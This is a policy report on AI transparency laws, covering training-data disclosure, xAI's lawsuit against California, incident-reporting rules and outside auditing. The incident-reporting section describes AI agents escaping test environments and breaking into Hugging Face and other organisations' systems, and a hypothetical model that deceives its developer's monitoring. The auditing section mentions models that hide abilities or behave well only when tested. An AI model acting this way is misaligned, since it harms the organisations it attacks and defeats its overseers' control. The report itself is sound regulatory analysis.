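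| Size | For text, one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Images, audio and video have their own bands |
| Public datasets | The names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences with rightsholders, and for what types of content |
| Other private datasets | The names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest |
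| Crawled data | The names of its crawlers, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from users, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which models generated it |
| Processing | How it respects opt-outs from copyright holders and removes illegal content |

The size bands reveal very little. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both GPT-3, with datasets of about 500 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, trained on about 6 trillion.

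The disclosure form does not require a developer to name the companies that license data to it. That is reasonable with respect to the licensors, who already know about the contracts they signed. But a journalist whose employer licensed its archive may not know, and cannot find out from the form.

The list of domain names is the most demanding part. Developers must name the top 10% of the sites they crawled, so one that crawled ten million would have to name a million. Small companies can stop at the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Even a complete list would leave out 90% of the sites, so it would help a large newspaper much more than someone with a personal blog.

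The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California would have to count thousands of separate violations to reach a similar amount.

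### OpenAI's two summaries

OpenAI has published a summary under each law, so it is possible to compare what they got out of the same company.

| | California statement | EU form for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | OpenAI's systems in general | One |
| Sources | Public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data | The same broad kinds, with Common Crawl named as a public dataset |
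| Crawling | Not broken down by site | Names the crawler GPTBot, and lists kinds of site |
| Dates | Collection began around 2018 | Crawled data dates from about March 2013 |
| Synthetic data | OpenAI uses it | Generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed models |

OpenAI disclosed more on the EU form, mainly because its questions are narrower. Still, when asked for domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of site instead. The two dates look inconsistent, but both could be correct if OpenAI started collecting data in 2018 and some of that data came from older archives.

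Google covers even more with one California statement, which according to Shen and colleagues applies to all of its generative AI services, including those in advertising, Pixel phones, Search, YouTube and Gemini. In it, Google says that its datasets may include copyrighted material. That is a more direct admission than many companies have made, but it is true of almost any large collection of web pages, so an author can't tell from it whether a particular work was used.

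### Grades from Dublin

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab and the Mozilla Foundation have been finding and grading the European summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz describe the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). Each summary gets a transparency grade, based on whether the information is clear, complete and detailed enough, and a usefulness grade, based on whether people can use the document to exercise their rights, such as those under copyright or data protection law.

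An exhaustive search found only five training-data summaries by 12 January 2026. The later figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| | January 2026 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 5 | 39 | 80 |
| Summaries graded | 5 | 38 | 64 |
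| Models that seem to lack a required summary | – | 20 | 46 |

The threat of fines probably explains some of the increase. In August the lab could find only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it also had summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. However, the share of summaries that were missing rose from 34% in August to 37% in December, because developers kept releasing models and the lab kept finding more missing summaries.

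Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries. The list also includes four IBM models and two from Writer, and the lab has found no summary from either company. This is surprising because IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in Stanford's 2025 transparency index, and IBM earned every point for training data. A company can evidently tell the public a lot about its data without filling in the EU's form. The lab describes its list as preliminary, and some of these summaries may exist but not have been found.

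The grades run from A+ to F. The table shows one summary from each of fifteen developers.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Adobe, Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
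| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Open projects have most of the top scores in the table, as expected from teams that planned from the start to publish their data. But Bria, which sells image generators, shows that commercial developers can score well too. It advertises that it trains on licensed images, so it has less to hide than most.

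The leading labs' summaries have stayed mediocre. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, received a C+ and a D+, even though the AI Office gained the power to issue fines between those two releases. Anthropic's grades are nearly as uniform. These companies may have published summaries because of the deadline, but they haven't yet started disclosing more in them. The companies that were most secretive before have changed the most. xAI and Mistral earned no points for training data in Stanford's index, and each now gets about the same grade as Google.

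### What the summaries leave out

The most important omission is the list of websites. The lab reported in August that no developer had named the sites it crawled, although the form explicitly asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' comments, but the researchers found no scraped domains named in Anthropic's summaries.

Common Crawl could have partly made up for this. The archive comes out in dated versions, and anyone can look up which pages a version contains. Most developers disclosed that they had used Common Crawl but not which versions, so website owners can't check whether their pages were included. Some companies, such as Mistral, did not name their crawlers either, and a site owner needs a crawler's name to block it from future collection.

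Other answers are vague. Anthropic wrote that "some" data dated from before a certain point, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a particular measure to filter out illegal content. Neither answer makes clear what the company did for the model in question. xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its summary for Grok, even though the form has a section on illegal content.

Summaries can also be difficult to match to models. Google wrote one document for a whole family of Gemini models, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones, which often revealed differences between related models. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but researchers couldn't find one for the related models Sol and Terra. They found several summaries almost by accident, including OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with the company's model documentation.

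The lab concludes that most developers are trying "to box-tick their way out" of their obligations. It grades strictly because it wants summaries that people can use to enforce their rights, and the AI Office could accept less. But the form asks for domain names, so a developer that omits them has left a question unanswered, however useful the rest of the summary is. The AI Office has approached more than 30 companies about their summaries and copyright policies. According to the lab, which cites reporting by Euractiv, the office is now investigating whether the summaries comply.

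### xAI's case against California

xAI sued to block AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short summary that it said gave away no trade secrets. The case, xAI v. Bonta, is named after California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law during the lawsuit, xAI made three arguments:

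- The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says its knowledge of its datasets is a trade secret, and that publication would destroy the secret's value.
- The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to say things against their will. xAI says California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok.
- The law is too vague to follow, because it doesn't define terms such as "dataset" and "data point".

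Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his reasoning in detail. He agreed that xAI had the right to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against the company. But he found the trade secret argument too abstract. xAI had not claimed that its datasets were unique or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them, and it had written that many AI companies' datasets overlap. He was also unconvinced by the complaint about vagueness, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its court papers without apparent difficulty.

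xAI's free speech argument came closest to succeeding. Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. American courts allow more regulation of commercial speech than of other kinds. xAI argued that no consumer could usefully judge a model from information about its training data, which Bernal found hard to believe. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, partly because neither side had yet given much evidence on whether the law required more than necessary. As the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*, he did not rule that AB 2013 is constitutional.

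xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers have to keep publishing summaries in the meantime.

The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law.

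| Level of review | Who favours it | What California would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | xAI | A compelling purpose, and a rule that fits it tightly |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Judge Bernal, in March | A substantial purpose, and a rule that directly serves it without demanding more than necessary |
| Rational basis | California | A reasonable purpose, for a disclosure that is factual and uncontroversial |

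A broad ruling for xAI under strict scrutiny could endanger many other disclosure laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting the state, told Transformer he expected the courts to lean towards California. But according to Transformer, even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing over such laws.

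Other companies' summaries weaken xAI's argument about trade secrets. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both complied with general summaries. If California accepts those, xAI would have to explain why the same level of detail would hurt it more than its competitors. But the law's coverage of models released before it existed helps xAI, because companies could reasonably have expected at the time to keep their data secret.

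California's lawyers defend the law by arguing that it requires only high-level descriptions, but such descriptions tell authors little. If the attorney general insisted on more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's claim that it is losing trade secrets would also be more plausible.

*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), which supports the law, compares a summary to a list of ingredients. Its example of what transparency can achieve is the discovery of child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind an early image generator. But researchers found that material by examining the dataset itself. A high-level summary would not have revealed it, and the generator's developer could have written one in good faith without knowing the material was there.

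### Would full compliance be enough?

Even if every developer filled in every field honestly, many people would still not get answers to their questions. Shen and colleagues at Stanford call this the "specification gap" between what a disclosure law is supposed to achieve and what it requires. They identify the minimum a developer would have to disclose to answer different questions.

| Question | Least disclosure that could answer it |
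|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A description of the data |
| Did the developer license what it used? | A description of how it obtained the data |
| Did it train on my book, my website or my name? | A search that answers yes or no |
| Are the questions from a public test in the data? | A search that answers yes or no |
| Is the data representative of the population? | A large random sample, or all of the data |

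California and the EU require only descriptions. Shen and colleagues know of no policy that gives people a search.

They also identify an "enforcement gap", which they illustrate with food labels, a favourite comparison among supporters of AI transparency. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food, but it is much harder to check a training data summary against the finished model. The model's output is poor evidence for or against the summary, because a model can memorise a passage without ever repeating it to a user, and can also produce, word for word, a passage that was not in its training data.

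A detailed disclosure can lead to a copyright suit that costs far more than California's $2,500 penalty, so a developer that thinks only about money may prefer to break the disclosure law. The EU's larger fines change this calculation only if companies believe the AI Office will impose them.

The "impact gap" is the failure of published information to change anyone's behaviour. Most leading models train on as much of the internet as their developers can gather, so a customer who objects has few alternatives. Companies can also respond to a law by disclosing too much. When the United States began requiring sesame on allergen labels, more companies listed it as an ingredient because listing it was less risky than leaving it out. Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted works protects the company in much the same way.

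This argument is weaker than the other two, because consumers are not the only people who read disclosures. Shen and colleagues recommend writing them for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can interpret them for everyone else, as the Dublin lab already does. They also recommend requiring every developer to file its summary on a single website, which would make the lab's work easier.

Orr (2026) makes a different criticism in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, arguing that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its makers chose that content. A developer's crawler follows rules about which pages to fetch first and how to find new ones, and research on crawlers shows that these rules can favour older, well-connected sites in English from established institutions. A summary written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look tidy and doesn't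 show readers what the developer could have done differently.

Orr is right about bias, and probably about quality. Two developers could truthfully report that they used Common Crawl, yet end up with very different models because they filtered it differently. But his argument is weaker for copyright. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her book needs to know what is in the dataset, and the developer's reasons are secondary. Those reasons are also what developers can best justify keeping secret, because rivals could use them.

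### Other ways to open the data

One alternative is a public search tool where an author could enter a title or a passage and find out whether it was in the training data. This would provide information that the current summaries leave out, without requiring developers to publish the data or reveal how they weighted it. Anyone can already build such a tool for Olmo 3, because its data is public.

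It is hard to decide what counts as a match. A tool that looks for exact wording would miss translations, paraphrases and copies with scanning errors, and a developer could lightly edit its texts to avoid matches. A looser tool would produce false matches, such as flagging a novel when the data contains only a review that quotes it. Someone would also need access to the data to verify the results. If a developer had pirated books in its data, the tool would give their authors evidence for a lawsuit, so companies would fight this design harder than they would fight any summary.

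The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, would handle disclosure requests one at a time through the courts. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work could get a subpoena from a federal court without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to provide records that identify the works it used. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the owner's work unless it proved otherwise, which would give developers a reason to comply that AB 2013 does not.

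A court order still doesn't guarantee a full answer. In a copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, over a period of 17 years, that it had used for training. At a hearing in September 2026, the judge said this number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs had lawyers who could challenge the list, but an author with only a subpoena might have to accept the developer's answer.

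Confidential filing with a regulator would suit the information that rivals want most, such as how developers filter their data, the proportions they use and why they choose one source over another. SB 53 already lets developers remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, and Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that makes a law easier to defend in court. A regulator could use confidential files to check public summaries and investigate problems that no author would notice. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that removing dangerous material from the training data is probably the best protection against chemical and biological misuse, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. A regulator could find out without publishing a guide to what was removed. But it would need staff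 who understand the files, and Shen and colleagues think government agencies have few such people. Authors would learn nothing from the files unless the regulator answered their questions.

Approved researchers could instead examine a random sample of the data under confidentiality rules. A sample would let them measure common features, such as the share of text in each language, but it is a poor way to find a single work. If they read one document in every thousand, they would have a 99.9% chance of missing any particular one. They could also miss a rare but serious problem, such as a few hundred illegal images among billions.

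A publisher can check whether a model was trained on its pages without the developer's cooperation, by hiding a unique string of text, known as a canary, in the pages and later testing the model for traces of it. This can provide strong evidence, but only for pages that the publisher marked before a crawler collected them, and a developer could try to filter the canaries out. Researchers are also working on cryptographic proofs, with which a developer would lock in a record of its dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. A regulator could then trust the record without watching the training run. This would not work for existing models, because the developer must make the record before training starts.

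## What must companies now report about risk, and to whom?

Laws on risk require developers to publish some information and give some to officials in confidence, whereas training-data laws mostly require public summaries. The three risk laws that matter most for frontier models are California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the EU AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025.

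### What each law requires

The American columns below come from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Most of the European column comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that covers the most capable models.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
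| Public documents | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For officials | Summaries of risk assessments about internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | The full framework, the full report on each model, and incident reports |
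| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law protects | The same | In public summaries, sensitive business details and anything that would weaken safeguards. In the AI Office's copy of the model report, only what national security law requires |
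| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for new models, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the one in the two state laws, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under the EU rules but under neither state law. Both state laws also require smaller companies with frontier models to report incidents, but their fines for missing documents and unreported incidents apply only to large developers.

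California and New York let developers decide most of what goes into a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company secures unreleased models and uses outside testers, but the company sets its own danger thresholds. The company must follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can sue if it does not. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a loose framework is harder to violate. New York's wording is slightly tougher, since developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it. In either state, a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

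Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model no later than it releases the model, and a system card can serve as the report. The duty applies as soon as outsiders can use a large enough model, unless they have it mainly to develop or evaluate it. There is no exception for previews, so Google could not easily publish a card late again, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the six-page card that critics found meagre might well have satisfied the law, which requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

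Companies that follow the EU code tell officials much more. Their report on a model must give all the test results that bear on serious risks, explain how they ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. State officials in America see the same version of the report on a released model as the public. Companies give them confidential information only about internal use and incidents.

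Article 55 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, legally requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code sets the deadlines in days. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the article.

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for one violation in California, about what it takes in every half hour.

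### A breach during internal testing

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The model escapes its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and copies passwords. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $20 million. Apart from the invented cost, this is close to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

SB 53 does cover the model, even though no outsider has used it, and the state's incident form has to ask whether internal use was involved. The difficulty is that the developer must report only a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

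- Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the scale of what could happen in one incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of the model, and a person dies or is injured.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

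The break-in does not fit any of the first three. It might fit the fourth if the model had hidden its actions from staff, but escaping through a software flaw is not obviously deception, so the developer would probably not have to report anything. If the model had deceived staff in a way that fit the fourth, the developer would have 15 days from discovery to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

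New York uses the same four kinds of incident, so the answer there will probably be the same from January 2027. Developers must send any required report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They have 72 hours to report, starting when they determine that an incident has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe one has. The act also lets the office consider extra reporting requirements, so it could narrow the gap without a new law.

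The EU code sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with no minimum level of damage. A developer has five days after learning that its model was involved in one to send the AI Office a first report. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025).

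The table varies the case to show where the laws part.

| What the model does | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code, if the Act covers the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a company, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Probably no report | 5 days |
| Also deceives its developer's monitoring in a dangerous way | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Escapes control and causes a death | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days for the death, 5 for any serious breach |
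| Does lasting damage to a power grid, costing under $1 billion, and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Probably no report | 2 days |

The last row is the hardest to defend. A state that wants early warning of catastrophes would surely want to hear about a model that had damaged a power grid, even if the damage came to $900 million. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, draw a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack and call for better information-sharing rules.

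Europe's definition of a serious incident also has a weak point, because the Act's own list omits cybersecurity breaches. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide from the law firm Steptoe, lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Many cybersecurity breaches would qualify anyway, for instance by exposing personal data, but a company that had not signed the code could argue that a break-in with little damage did not qualify.

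None of these reporting rules requires a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the EU rules had applied, a report to the AI Office would have been due by 17 August. The September email to the Australian agency would not have been late under any of the three laws.

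All the deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident, so they don't give developers a reason to search their records. The EU code partly addresses this. Its signatories agree to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, and to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports and research papers.

### Does Europe exempt research?

The European answer to the test case depends on whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Lawyers who doubt that it does rely on two provisions described in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before a model's release. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. If the prototype is not legally a general-purpose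 model, its developer owes no report under Article 55. Such an exemption makes sense because developers train many experimental models that they never release.

The exemption may not cover this model, because it left its test environment. Real-world testing is not exempt, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. A regulator could argue that the test became a real-world one when the model reached someone else's servers. The developer could answer that it never meant to run a real-world test, and that an accident does not make it one.

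The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. Recital 115 similarly calls for a report when a model's "development or use" causes a serious incident. However, recitals explain an EU law and cannot create duties by themselves, and both passages could refer to further work on a model already on sale.

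According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, duties can apply to a model that a developer uses for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's chatbot might be covered, but one that has only been run in a hacking test probably would not be.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the attack. According to Arnold and Llerena, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model carried it out. If Sol was on the EU market by then, the exemption could not protect it, whatever the status of the other model. The Commission would have a much harder case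 if a prototype alone carried out an attack, and the developer might well win on the wording of the Act. MLex reported that lawmakers and legal experts were already asking whether the law needs an update.

### California's first year

Outsiders can learn very little about what companies have reported to California confidentially. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report with anonymised totals, but only from 1 January 2027, so none was available in early December 2026. New York's equivalent starts in 2028. The totals will show whether companies report anything, but a low number could mean that little went wrong, that the definition of a reportable incident excluded what did, or that companies broke the law by not reporting.

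The published documents are easier to check. In February 2026 the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

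A watchdog can make such a complaint only because the framework is public. It can't take the complaint to court, because SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for a fine. OpenAI's defence also shows how much the law depends on rules written by the companies it regulates. A developer that wrote an unclear rule can argue for the reading that suits it, and the law protects reasonable, good-faith statements about compliance.

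### What the AI Office has asked

Accounts of the AI Office's inquiries differ on when it sent its questions and what they were about. The Commission was already discussing the breaches with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes a broad set of requests to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk.

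Accounts from October describe something narrower. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. On 14 October Virkkunen said the requests included questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to those two companies to October.

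The AI Office most likely sent at least two rounds of questions. It sent general questions in August, perhaps including those about training-data summaries and copyright that went to more than 30 companies. It then sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's remarks could describe either round. The second round may also have gone out before October and only become public then.

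On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc's summary of the report, officials also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. That charge would fit OpenAI's case better than a failure to report, since the company did tell the AI Office about Hugging Face, but the definition in Article 3(63) would still be an obstacle.

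The AI Office may prefer to avoid a dispute over that definition. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If they fail, it can demand documents and access to models, order changes, and in serious cases have a model withdrawn from the market. A company can be fined just for answering a formal request inaccurately, so a formal request is more useful than an informal dialogue even if no investigation follows.

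Staffing limits how many answers the office can examine properly. Forty of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. The Commission can also call on outside scientists, and on 9 October it convened its expert panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

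### Employees who report concerns

State officials receive summaries that developers write, and even the AI Office relies heavily on documents from the developer. If a company left out a bad result, an official might never notice, but the employee who ran the test would. OpenAI disputed claims that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident, and only insiders could have known who was right.

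SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them.

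The rules of proof favour the employee. An employee who sues after losing a job must show that reporting the concern was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports each quarter with directors and officers who are not accused of wrongdoing.

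These protections have gaps. This section does not protect an engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden test result, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a legal violation. It also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. The narrow definition of an incident limits the protections further. In the test case above, the law probably did not require the company to report the break-in, so an employee who thought it should might have no legal violation to cite and would have to argue that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

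The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on general labour law. In Europe, the code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", alongside measures such as anonymous staff surveys. Its chairs acknowledged that existing legal protections were limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the office has since launched a whistleblower tool.

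An employee in San Francisco who used that tool could not count on SB 53 for protection, because its whistleblower section does not list foreign regulators among the people an employee may safely tell. If the company had signed the EU code, retaliating would break its commitments, but that would help a fired employee much less than a right to sue in a Californian court.

### Proposals in Congress

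The United States has no federal law like SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House in early December. Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford announced a transparency bill on 24 September. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

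The commission has long experience punishing companies for misleading the public, so it could readily pursue a developer whose system card contradicted the company's own records. It has much less experience judging the quality of biology tests. The FRONTIER Act instead relies for enforcement on the commerce secretary, whose department already has CAISI's testers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which release-day reports tend to miss (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If AI takes over more of this work than it did for GPT-6 Astra, a developer's private models could improve much faster than its public ones, and a government that read only system cards would learn of this late.

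California's quarterly summaries might include some of this, but only if a company has assessed a catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU code comes closer, because signatories must give the AI Office a high-level description of how they plan to develop a model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models. A federal version would probably have to be confidential too.

Congress could also reduce duplicate reporting without overriding the states. Both state laws let officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, and New York would then require only a copy of the federal report. A strict federal rule could therefore give developers worried about differing state incident rules most of the relief they want.

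## Can outside testers and auditors check what companies say?

Most of what officials and the public know about frontier models comes from documents that developers write about themselves. To check these documents, outsiders need access to things the developer controls, such as the model, its internal workings or the company's files. Outside testing grew considerably in 2026, and testers have already found weak arguments and optimistic wording. But developers still decide who gets access, what testers see and often what they may publish.

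### What each kind of access can show

When Casper, Ezell and colleagues published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), outside testers of leading models could usually only send in questions and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. The paper argued that auditors also need "white-box" access to a model's weights and internal signals, and "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and the company's own test results. Testers often also ask for a version of the model without its safeguards.

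| Access | A company claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the finished model | Our safeguards stop users from getting help with weapons | Whether a question nobody tried would get through |
| A version without safeguards | The model does not know enough to help a novice | Whether the model is hiding what it can do |
| Weights and internal signals | The model does not behave well only because it recognises a test | How the company trained it, and what staff knew |
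| Records and interviews | We tested before release, and we licensed these books | Whether the files are complete and the staff candid |

Questioning the finished model is much better for refuting a claim than for confirming it. A single harmful answer disproves a claim that the model never gives one. But if a tester tries 3,000 typical requests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a model that handles ten million such requests a day would fail about ten thousand times a day. Attackers choose their questions carefully, so they could cause failures much more often.

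Testers who have a version of a model without safeguards can tell whether it is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. When GPT-6 Astra refused questions in OpenAI's laboratory test, the company had to guess how to count the refusals. A tester with a version that never refused could have marked the answers instead.

A tester who has the model's weights can retrain it on a few examples to see whether a hidden ability appears, or look for internal signs that it has detected the test. Researchers are still not very good at reading these signs, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe.

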